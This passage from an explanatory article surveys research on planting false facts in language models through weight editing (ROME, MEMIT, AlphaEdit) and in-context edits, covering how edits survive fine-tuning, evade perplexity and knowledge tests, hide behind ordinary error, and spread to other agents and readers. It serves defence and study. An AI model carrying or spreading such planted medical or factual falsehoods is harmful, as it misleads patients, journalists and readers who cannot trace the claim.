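MEND fits the general pattern on zsRE, where fine-tuning Llama 3.1 with DoRA after 1,000 MEND edits lowered edit success from 82 to 63 percent. On CounterFact, MEND had failed almost completely before any fine-tuning, so those results can't be used to judge whether its edits persist.

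The training data also matter. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, edits fared up to 14 points worse after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, than after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. Training on factual material may disturb edited facts more, but the researchers also suspect that their training settings didn't suit HotpotQA.

### Removing an edit or damaging the model

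After full fine-tuning, Llama2 scored near 50 percent on its CounterFact edits, whichever editing method came before. That is chance level on this test, so the score doesn't show that half the edits survived. Full fine-tuning also damaged locality, the model's accuracy on unrelated facts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama2 scored 84 percent on unrelated CounterFact facts. LoRA left this at 81 percent, while full fine-tuning cut it to 52. The fully fine-tuned model had lost facts in general, including the planted ones.

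Cheng and colleagues argue that such forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the fine-tuned models did well on the commonsense tasks. But the models had just been trained on those tasks, so good scores can't show that older knowledge survived. The locality scores are better evidence, and suggest that LoRA removed edits fairly selectively on Llama2 and that full fine-tuning did not.

In GPT-J, by contrast, full fine-tuning left almost all of the edits intact, but the model also learned much less. With 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, it averaged 38.5 percent on the commonsense tasks after full fine-tuning and 60.8 percent after LoRA. Edits may survive some training runs because those runs change the model little, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the 100 edits also survived LoRA.

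### Edited facts last less well than learned ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it learned in pre-training, its original training on a huge body of text. If edited facts faded at the same rate, their loss would not be specific to editing. Wen and Zhang (2025) compared the two kinds of fact in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They chose 50 facts to edit and 100 others to leave alone. The unedited model answered all 150 correctly and with some confidence.

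Most of their experiments used GPT-2 XL. They edited one fact at a time with ROME, MALMEN or fine-tuning of a single layer, and ten at a time with MEMIT. They then trained each edited model on ordinary web text, on short factual statements, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or on following instructions. They removed training text that shared key words with the edited facts, so that the remaining text would not directly contradict them.

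The model still gave the right answer for about 80 percent of the facts from pre-training, regardless of the editing method or the further training. It generally did worse on edited facts, by an amount that depended on both the method and the training. ROME's edits lasted poorly after training on web text, reviews and instructions, but were the most durable after training on short factual statements. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to the format of the statement used for the edit, so training in the same format preserves it. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as facts from pre-training, except after training on factual statements.

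Wen and Zhang repeated the instruction training on Llama3-8B, with 100,000 examples:

| Share of facts retained | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Facts from pre-training | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

The match between the two MALMEN figures is partly a coincidence. Every edit worked at the start, so the edited facts fell from 100 to 81.5 percent during fine-tuning. The facts from pre-training had already dropped to about 80 percent when the researchers made the edit, and fine-tuning barely changed that.

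Wen and Zhang think pre-trained facts are sturdier than edited ones because the model saw each fact in many wordings during training and stored it across many layers, whereas an edit usually relies on one wording and changes one layer or a few. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that edits shifted the hidden states slightly, starting at the edited layers, while fine-tuning shifted them much further and across more of the model. The two shifts were nearly at right angles, so fine-tuning weakened the edit by moving the model far in other directions rather than by pushing it back towards the original answer.

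### What the model answers once an edit has gone

Finetuning can remove an edit without restoring the correct answer. In one of Wen and Zhang's examples, the original GPT-2 XL gave Microsoft a 26 percent probability as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. ROME changed the answer to Apple, at 99 percent. After two passes through the web text, the top three answers were Intel, Nokia and Google, with neither Apple nor Microsoft among them.

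Cheng and colleagues found similar cases. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. Another edit moved the television series *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered India again. They noticed that the edits that lasted often had common words as their targets, such as "English" or "piano", while edits to rarer words, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to vanish. They base this on a handful of examples, and the lost edits to Philadelphia and Poland don't fit the pattern, because neither word is rare.

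For the medical company, a weakened edit may therefore leave the model giving a wrong answer about the drug. That answer is less useful to an attacker who wanted a specific one, but it can still harm a patient. The company is also less likely to suspect tampering, because an error that serves nobody's purpose looks like a normal mistake.

### Training only some of the layers

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every layer, so one way to clean a suspect model might be to train only the layers likely to contain an edit. Cheng and colleagues tried this and report that training only the edited layers removed more edits than training all layers. Surprisingly, so did training only the unedited layers. Their explanation is that a fact depends on many layers working together, so a change in any of them can disrupt it.

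The figures for Llama2 don't support the comparison with training all layers. The scores the paper gives for Llama2 after training all layers, 98 percent for 100 edits and 90.55 percent for 1,000, are identical to those it gives elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. Llama2's own scores, from the paper's full results, change the picture. All of these are for AlphaEdit on CounterFact:

| Llama2, edit success | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
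|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 99.1% |
| All layers, LoRA | 66% | 52.4% |
| All layers, DoRA | 61% | 56.9% |
| Edited layers only | 66% | 57.8% |
| Other layers only | 72% | 60.3% |

In these results, training all the layers removed at least as many edits as training some of them. With 100 edits, training only the edited layers also led to a lower average score on the commonsense tasks (65 percent) than training only the other layers (81 percent). As a way to remove edits, training only the edited layers seems to offer a finetuner no advantage over ordinary LoRA.

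Wen and Zhang's results agree with the corrected reading. They used ROME to edit layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained a window of five layers at a time. The edit degraded most when the window was centered on layer 10. In a related test, when they trained only the layers after layer 40, edited facts survived just as well as facts from pre-training. A finetuner who trains only the last few layers to save computing power is therefore likely to keep any edits in the earlier ones.

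On Llama2, 28 of 100 edits failed even though the researchers had not changed the edited layers. The way these edits work helps explain why. An edited matrix returns the new value for one particular key, which the earlier layers produce. If fine-tuning changes those layers, they may produce a slightly different key for the subject, and the unchanged matrix then returns something else. Later layers matter too, because they turn the returned value into a word.

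### Why AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile

After LoRA finetuning of Llama2, 1,000 edits from CounterFact had a success rate of 94 percent when made with MEMIT and 52 percent when made with AlphaEdit. The ranking reversed on GPT-J with 10,000 edits from the same dataset, where AlphaEdit stayed at 99 percent after LoRA and MEMIT fell from 99 to 94.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's main strength, confining its changes to directions that stored facts hardly use, also makes its edits vulnerable to fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning concentrates on other directions, and that changes outside those are unstable and can shrink or rotate. The argument is incomplete, since one might expect an edit to be safest in the directions that fine-tuning changes least.

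A shift in the key could supply the missing step, though neither study tested this. Return to the two-number example, with W as the identity matrix, but let the stored keys use the second direction very little, so that C = diag(1, 0.01). The subject's key is (1, 0.1) and the edit should return (1, 3). AlphaEdit may only change what the matrix does with the second entry, so it has to multiply 0.1 by 30. ROME can use both entries, and its formula gives the second row of W′ as (1.45, 15.5). Now suppose fine-tuning in earlier layers moves the key to (1, 0.05):

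AlphaEdit: 30 × 0.05 = 1.5

ROME: 1.45 × 1 + 15.5 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2

Both outputs should be 3. AlphaEdit's output loses half its value because it relies entirely on the small entry that changed. ROME's loses about a quarter, but ROME also changes the output for the stored key (1, 0), which AlphaEdit leaves unchanged. If real models behave like this, the restriction that protects other facts from the edit also makes the edit rely on fewer entries, so it is easier to weaken.

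### What a finetuner can infer

Ordinary adaptation weakens many edits, sometimes drastically, but a finetuner can't assume that it has removed them all. If a base model contained five malicious edits and each independently had the 37.4 percent chance of surviving that Wen and Zhang measured for ROME on Llama3-8B, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.626⁵, or about 90 percent.

Even if LoRA finetuning makes an edit's effect disappear, the edit remains in the base model's weights. LoRA leaves the edited matrix W′ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the adapted layer computes with W′ + BA. If the finetuner later drops the added weights, or trains a new set for another customer on the same base, the planted answer can come back.

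The finetuner's own tests may not reveal the edits either. Cheng and colleagues found that editing a model before fine-tuning usually made the fine-tuning less effective. On the commonsense tasks, 122 of 144 fine-tuned models did worse than their unedited counterparts. In the worst case, Llama2 scored 36 percent after LoRA instead of 80. But most of the differences were far smaller, and repeating the training with another random seed could move the average by 4 or 5 points. The edited models also had at least 100 edits each. A finetuner with no unedited copy for comparison would hardly notice the effect of a single edit.

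The survival of edits can depend on how many were made, which makes it hard to apply the percentages to a real attack. On GPT-J, LoRA finetuning reduced the success of MEMIT edits more when the batch was larger. Success on zsRE afterwards was 89 percent for 100 edits, 85 percent for 1,000 and 67 percent for 10,000. An attacker who plants a handful of facts would make fewer than 100 edits, but that doesn't guarantee that they last. When Wen and Zhang edited one fact at a time with ROME, most of the edits on Llama3-8B disappeared after finetuning.

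Both studies also used small models, none with more than 8 billion weights, and one of them, GPT-2 XL, dates from 2019. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* describes a more recent method, based on localized fine-tuning, that handled 100,000 edits and worked on models with 72 billion weights. Edits made with this method may persist better or worse than those made with ROME or MEMIT.

Neither study involved training a model on medical records or source code. Wen and Zhang deliberately removed text related to the edited facts, whereas a medical company's data might state the correct fact about the drug many times. Training on that data could overwrite the falsehood more reliably than unrelated training does. It would help least with facts the data never mention, which the company is also least likely to test.

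The low vulnerability that Youssef and colleagues assign to finetuners thus depends on how carefully finetuners choose the base model, not on the training they do afterwards. Finetuners should compare the download's hash with the one the creator published before full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning changes the hash. If the hashes don't match, or the creator hasn't published one, finetuners can look for signs of editing in the weight matrices, which a later section covers.

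## Direct users: choosing and questioning an altered model

Clinicians who handle patient records and journalists who protect sources have reason to run open-weight models on their own machines. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) expect hospitals to rely on such models because medicine has strict privacy requirements. Users of these models have to judge for themselves whether the weights are sound. Youssef and colleagues warn that users may be tempted by the promise of better results in their field to download a model from an untrustworthy source and recommend it to their peers.

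### Choosing a model

Comparing a medical model's hash with that of the original release is little help in detecting malicious edits, because legitimate adaptation also changes the hash. A clinician therefore has to rely on the publisher's reputation and on tests of the model.

One common test is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Lower values are better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

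N is the number of tokens in the text. If N is 10,000 and an edit makes one token a hundred times less probable, perplexity rises by a factor of exp(ln 100 / 10,000), or about 1.0005, so a score of 7.82 would still round to 7.82.

Knowledge tests can also mislead because a user who sees a lower score can't tell a model with planted falsehoods from one that lost some knowledge during honest training. For *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals. The trained model scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU than the original. But a copy trained on the same statements with the true capitals lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference between the two could be due to chance.

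### Edits to medical facts

Han and colleagues provided early evidence that someone can plant medical falsehoods this way. They edited GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Meditron (a medical model based on Llama 2), which each have 6 to 8 billion weights. They used the same rank-one formula as ROME and changed about 1.1 percent of the weights, all in one layer.

One study tested 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as the claim that insulin treats low blood sugar. GPT-4o helped write the test material, and a doctor who checked 50 entries found that 47 fully matched the intended claim. The edits were highly successful and left perplexity unchanged.

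The preprint, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), gives figures for GPT-J on a slightly different set of 1,038 facts:

| GPT-J | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| False answer more probable than the true one | 2.41% | 99.7% |
| The same, for reworded prompts | 3.89% | 95.0% |
| Perplexity | 7.82 | 7.82 |

CounterFact also uses this looser kind of success measure. The published version instead counts how many tokens of the answer match the planted answer, so its success rates are not comparable with these.

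The edits also affected longer text. After an edit linking nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, to high blood sugar, GPT-J generated text describing the drug as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. Across the preprint's whole set, 79.8 percent of the model's completions were closer in meaning to the planted claim than before the edit. A completion can move closer to a claim without stating it, and random variation alone could move about half of them closer, so this result is weaker than it sounds.

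For a more realistic test, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The edited Llama 3 gave a different answer from the original in 36.0 percent of cases. This figure includes every changed answer, whether or not the new answer was wrong. They also describe a single edited model. If it contained all 1,048 edits, general damage to the model may explain some of the changes, since ROME begins to fail after a few dozen edits.

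They also argue that an edit in a base model carries over to every chatbot fine-tuned from it. In the Llama 2 experiments described in the previous section, however, fine-tuning removed many of the edits. Han and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger models, and the newest model they edited dates from April 2024.

Medical research since then has mostly addressed other questions. *MedREK* (2025) and *Beyond Memorization* (2025) are about making and evaluating useful updates to medical models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers attacks that don't use editing.

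### Questioning the answer

Suppose an edited model gives the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen as 8,000 mg, double the correct 4,000 mg, as in one example from Han and colleagues' preprint. A clinician who doubts the answer might rephrase the question, but the preprint's results for reworded prompts suggest that the model would usually repeat the false answer. Asking again later wouldn't help either, since a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. When Han and colleagues asked their edited models unrelated questions before returning to the planted claim, the models still repeated it.

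Follow-up questions have a better chance of exposing the edit. *MedREK* points out that a real change in medicine, such as a revised guideline, often affects several related facts. An edit that changes only the maximum dose may leave the model's warning about liver damage above 4,000 mg unchanged, so the two answers would contradict each other. The weak portability that Mao and colleagues measured for ROME makes such contradictions likely. But people tend to ask follow-up questions when an answer seems odd, so they have little reason to question a plausible falsehood.

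The most reliable check is to look up the dose in a source that doesn't depend on the model. Han and colleagues suggest automatically comparing a model's answers with a medical database such as PubMed. But they warn that an edited model that searches a database for the user might still direct the user to wrong information. Clinicians are also short of time, which is often why they ask a model.

### Ordinary error as cover

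Users have good reason to blame a false answer on ordinary unreliability, because language models make many mistakes without tampering. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. Newer models may do better, and the study did not cover models that people run on their own machines.

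In medicine, a model can also be wrong because the correct advice has changed. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) concerns this problem. A clinician who spots a wrong dose could reasonably assume that the model learned it from an old guideline.

Even widespread faults can go unnoticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites technical faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made its Claude models give worse answers. The faults remained undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

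An individual user who blames a wrong answer on poor performance is usually right, though Youssef and colleagues call this habit a security blind spot. Suppose 10 percent of answers to some question are wrong for ordinary reasons, and one downloaded copy in 1,000 has an edit that affects the same question. Of 1,000 users who ask it, about 100 get an ordinary error and one gets a planted falsehood. Blaming poor performance is therefore right about 99 percent of the time, which benefits the attacker.

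Many users won't notice the error. Youssef and colleagues cite studies from 2022 to 2024 in which people found text from language models credible because it was well structured and sounded academic. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* adds that models often support false health claims with long, scientific-sounding explanations, which make the claims more plausible and easier to remember. This evidence is about text from language models in general, so it only suggests how people would react to an edited model. Han and colleagues think well-informed users know about such errors and check more carefully, but that time pressure in hospitals can lead to undue trust.

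### From an answer to a decision

Users often want more than a single fact. A journalist may ask for a background briefing, or a clinician for a treatment recommendation. Testing the model with direct questions may reveal little about how it will handle such tasks.

Tian and Rizoiu studied this with a game played on eight city cards. One card shows a country's true capital, and another shows the false capital from the model's training. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8 percent of direct questions. Yet their answers led to the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the answers of models trained on true statements.

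The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-1.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But 12 of the 18 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one came from those 15 cases. So a user who asked this model directly and got the right capital could still get a wrong decision based on the same fact.

Their second experiment is closer to a journalist's work. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

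In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts claimed that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson. The claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine. The results varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12.

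These models learned from many false documents, whereas an edit changes one fact. Edited facts tend to carry over poorly to indirect tasks, so a single edited fact would probably appear in fewer briefings. But if it did appear in one, the journalist might not think to check a claim they hadn't asked about.

Han and colleagues consider an edit hardest to notice when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps. The planted fact may influence an early step while the user sees only the final result, which makes the mistake hard to trace.

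### When an intermediary changes the prompt

Many direct users reach a remote model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They can't inspect the model's weights, and their requests may pass through an intermediary before reaching the company that hosts the model. Intermediaries often add text to a user's question for good reasons, such as telling the model to answer in a certain style, but the added text could also contain an in-context edit that the user never sees.

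In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to undo such edits. They used IKE to plant false facts from CounterFact, which lengthened the average prompt from about 8 tokens to 877. A user who pays by the token might notice the increase on the bill, if the intermediary reports the count honestly.

Their solution is a reversal token, placed between the added text and the user's question, that makes the model ignore everything before it. This token is not a word. It is a vector of numbers that the model processes as if it were one. The researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust only this vector, so as to minimize

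L = KL(Pᵣ ‖ Pₒ) + KL(Pₙ ‖ Pₒ)

Pₒ is the set of probabilities the model gives for the next token when given only the question. Pᵣ is the set it gives for the edited prompt with the reversal token, and Pₙ is the set it gives for the question with the reversal token but no edit. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The first term therefore trains the token to cancel an edit, and the second trains it to have no effect when there is no edit.

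The table shows how often the model's next token matched its original answer, averaged over five training runs. The last row also averages over different numbers of reversal tokens.

| Prompt | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, no reversal | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Edited, one reversal token | 57.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Edited, ten reversal tokens | 71.6% | 82.5% | 84.4% |
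| Not edited, with reversal tokens | 84.3% | 86.3% | 91.5% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, a single reversal token restored most of the original answers. But reversal tokens also changed about 9 percent of that model's answers to prompts without an edit, and about 16 percent of GPT-2 XL's. Youssef and colleagues suggest using the tokens only once there is reason to suspect an edit. They also trained a classifier to spot edited answers from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed edits and false alarms, were 83 to 86 percent. The section on detection covers such classifiers.

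This method requires access to the model's weights, because finding the right vector involves repeatedly calculating how a small change to it would affect the model's predictions. The vector doesn't correspond to any word, so a user can't type it into a prompt, and the model's software has to accept it as a new token.

Youssef and colleagues therefore also looked for ordinary tokens with the same effect. The beginning-of-text marker worked fairly well on the two older models, restoring 76 percent of answers on GPT-2 XL and 61 percent on GPT-J. On Llama-3.1-8B, no ordinary token they found restored even 1 percent on average.

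The people who most need the method therefore cannot use it themselves. A company that hosts a model could offer a reversal token to customers who reach the model through an intermediary, but the intermediary could remove the token from the prompt. The token may also make the model ignore useful text that the service added, such as a current medical guideline. It restores only the model's original answer, which may be wrong.

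### Testing a hosted model

A user can also test whether a service provides the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test in which the user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports results of this test on three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On one service, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers statistically different from those of the official models. A service that passes may still be dishonest, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sends.

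More sensitive tests monitor a service for changes over time. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even if nobody changes the model, so the researchers averaged ten responses from each version before comparing them:

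S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

If S is larger than random fluctuation would explain, the model or the system that runs it has probably changed. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its average AUC, the chance that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one, was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.5 for guessing. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23 percent of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

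The later method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts after which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. The chance of picking a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose a small change to the model raises one of two tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the chance of that token rises from 50 to 50.2 percent. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99 percent, so repeated answers show that the tie is gone. On most of the commercial services they tested, finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests.

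It is unclear whether either method would detect a single edited fact, because the benchmark for both contains models altered by fine-tuning, random noise or the removal of weights, but none with a factual edit. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a model, which can affect the response to any prompt, even "x". A ROME edit mainly affects prompts about similar subjects. It would probably shift the response to "x" a little, but perhaps by less than that response already varies at random.

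A question about the edited subject would reveal the change much more clearly, but the tester would have to guess the subject. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used 25 prompts for Model Equality Testing. If an edit affected one of 100,000 equally likely subjects, 25 prompts about different subjects would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of including the right one.

An alarm also wouldn't show what had changed, and providers regularly update their models and software. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 14 models hosted by the company Fireworks and found nine likely changes, or about two per model per year. A tester who has only a service's earlier answers for comparison can't detect an edit that was there from the beginning.

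## Indirect users: reading output without knowing its source

Suppose a journalist asks an edited model for background on a new drug, and the answer contains a planted falsehood about the drug's side effects. The journalist puts the claim in an article, another website repeats it and cites the article, and a reader posts it on social media with a link to that website. The claim now has a named author and two published sources, but nothing in the post shows that it came from a language model, and the only record of the original answer is on the journalist's laptop.

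Youssef and colleagues say indirect users are highly vulnerable because they do not know where a claim came from. They note that one journalist's writing can reach millions of people. Flawed code from an edited model can spread similarly, through products whose users never see the code.

A published falsehood can also reach the answers of unedited models, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent case from China. Paid services filled the web with promotional articles about a smart wristband that doesn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. The case didn't involve an edited model, but articles written with one could have the same effect, and repairing the model would not remove them.

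### A simulated community of agents

Most experiments on this kind of spread use AI agents instead of people. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an edited model can pass a planted claim to unedited ones in conversation. They simulated a chatroom with five agents, all copies of the same language model with different names, personalities and hobbies. They instructed the agents to discuss the subject of the planted fact, and each agent could read everything the others wrote. In this scenario, the attacker controls one agent's weights but not its prompt, so the attacker can't instruct it to lie.

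The researchers first trained that agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, real or invented, and then used ROME to plant a false fact. They took 1,000 facts each from CounterFact and zsRE and tested two kinds of falsehood. A counterfactual claim might change a man's cause of death from tuberculosis to stomach cancer, while a toxic claim, which GPT-4 wrote to be harmful, might change it to a drug overdose.

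The table shows how often the four unaltered agents gave the planted answer after three rounds of conversation:

| Type of claim | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, from CounterFact | 42% | 38% | 51% |
| Counterfactual, from zsRE | 43% | 22% | 40% |
| Toxic, from CounterFact | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Toxic, from zsRE | 11% | 10% | 11% |

The rates rose gradually from round to round. Without any conversation, the same models gave the counterfactual answers 1 to 5 percent of the time and the toxic answers less than 1 percent of the time.

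Toxic claims spread less than counterfactual ones, and most of the difference seems to come from how often the edited agent stated them rather than how the other agents responded. The edited agent repeated toxic claims in 15 to 37 percent of cases and counterfactual claims in 44 to 80 percent. On average, the unaltered agents' rate was 63 percent of the edited agent's for toxic claims and 68 percent for counterfactual ones. Ju and colleagues think toxic claims spread less because the models' safety training makes them resist such content.

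The group also influenced the edited agent. The edited Vicuna agent repeated toxic CounterFact claims 97 percent of the time when questioned alone, but 25 percent of the time after the group conversation. Larger groups were harder to mislead. With ten Vicuna agents instead of five, the rate at which unaltered agents repeated counterfactual claims fell from 42 to 29 percent.

The extra training in persuasion raised the spread of CounterFact claims from 23 to 42 percent on Vicuna, but by less than 4 points on Llama 3 and Gemma. On those two models, a ROME edit spread almost as well without it.

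The planted claims also persisted after the conversations ended. Some unaltered agents saved the chats in a searchable store and consulted it when answering later questions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Even without the edited agent present, they gave the planted answer to 19 to 51 percent of questions about counterfactual claims and 2 to 23 percent of those about toxic ones.

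This was a simulation with small models from 2024 or earlier. Every conversation was about the planted fact, and the agents had no tools for checking it. In ordinary use, an edited fact might rarely come up.

### Later experiments

Newer models also adopt false claims from other agents. Yu and colleagues instructed one agent in a group of six to promote a false claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web, and those that accepted the claim published articles supporting it. When asked alone, none of the ten models accepted more than about 9 percent of the 540 claims. After ten rounds, average acceptance was 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 40 percent for Claude Opus 5, 50 percent for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 percent for Qwen3-32B. In a separate test on two small models, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point after the promoter stopped halfway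 through.

An edited fact would probably spread less easily than the claims in this experiment, which were about invented things, such as products, so the models had learned nothing that directly contradicted them. An edited fact usually conflicts with something the other models have learned. The promoter also argued for its claim in every round, whereas an edited model mentions the planted fact only when the subject comes up. But a lack of relevant knowledge can't fully explain the results, because four Qwen models accepted 82 percent of the claims that the researchers had classed as impossible.

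In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three agents a false passage and had the three debate a question. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed with its peers. It had more influence because it disagreed more often, in 50 to 93 percent of pairings, compared with 7 to 39 percent for agents that hadn't read the passage. A one-sentence warning that information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the agents decided by vote.

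The evidence on software is more reassuring. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, edited one of three coding agents to answer a programming question wrongly, such as which function removes duplicates from a list. After a ROME edit, the group's success rate on short programming tasks fell from 30.7 to 29.9 percent with Llama 3.1 and from 71.5 to 71.0 percent with Qwen 2.5. The agents tended to avoid the disputed function and solve the task another way, although this stopped working with too many planted errors.

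These errors were relatively easy to catch because code that calls a nonexistent function fails when it runs, whereas code with a security flaw can run normally and pass the same tests. The result is therefore little evidence that the planted vulnerabilities Youssef and colleagues describe would be caught.

### From agents to people

People could be harder to mislead than these agents because they have their own experience and can look things up. But they often read quickly and have no instructions to assess each claim, which could make them easier to mislead.

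The strongest recent evidence from human participants is about conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The AI systems lost their advantage over debaters when the researchers limited them to human writing speed and message length, which suggests that the advantage came from how much information they could provide.

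Participants were poor at noticing false information. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also linked to opinion change about as strongly as accurate ones. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so one planted falsehood could easily go unnoticed.

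Indirect users read a finished text instead of having a conversation. The text can't respond to their doubts or adapt to their views, and nobody pays them to spend 14 minutes on it, the median length of the conversations in the experiment. An article may therefore not shift opinions by the same amount. The difficulty of recognizing false claims is more likely to carry over, since readers can't question the model.

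An opinion about policy also differs from a belief about a fact. Someone who has never heard of a drug has no view of its side effects to give up, and might accept a false claim about them more easily than a new position on immigration. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Belief in a single false fact might fade faster or slower, and readers who see the claim repeated elsewhere may be more likely to remember it.

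### How many people one edit could reach

A simple calculation shows how a planted claim can reach more indirect users than direct ones:

readings = answers given × share about the edited fact × share published × readers per publication

Suppose 1,000 people use an edited model and each gets 1,000 answers, for a total of one million. One answer in 10,000 concerns the edited fact, and the model always gives the planted version, so direct users see the false claim 100 times. If they publish 5 percent of those answers without correcting them, and each of the five publications averages 500 readers, indirect users see the claim 2,500 times.

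All these numbers are assumptions. The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Factor | Low value | Readings | High value | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 100,000 | 250 | 10 million | 25,000 |
| Share about the edited fact | 1 in 100,000 | 250 | 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Share published | 1% | 500 | 25% | 12,500 |
| Readers per publication | 10 | 50 | 1 million | 5 million |

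Doubling any factor doubles the result, but the number of readers matters most because it varies most. An internal report may have ten readers and a national news story a million. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the number of people who see a persuasive message tends to vary far more than its effect on each of them.

Outcomes would vary widely around this average, because most edits would reach few people and a rare one would reach a great many. If each publication had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a million people, the chance that any of the five did so would be only 0.5 percent. That chance would still add 5,000 to the expected number of readings, twice the original estimate.

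If 5 percent of answers are published, indirect users see the claim more often than direct users once the average publication has more than 20 readers. If one reader in five tells one new person, and one in five of those people does the same, and so on, the number of indirect users who see the claim rises by a quarter, because 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

These figures are counts of readings, not of people who believe the claim. They leave out answers on other subjects that the edit may have changed, and they are calculated as if the model repeats the falsehood every time, though edited models often fail to do so in longer or less direct tasks.

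### Editorial checks, independent sources and labels

An editor who removes a false claim before publication protects everyone who would have read it. To check a claim, the editor, like a clinician who doubts an answer, needs a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as the drug's official safety information. But editors have limited time, and they may give a plausible background detail less attention than an accusation or a surprising statistic.

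Many social media posts are published without an editor checking them. Writing in 2025, Youssef and colleagues were particularly concerned about this because major platforms were abandoning fact-checking.

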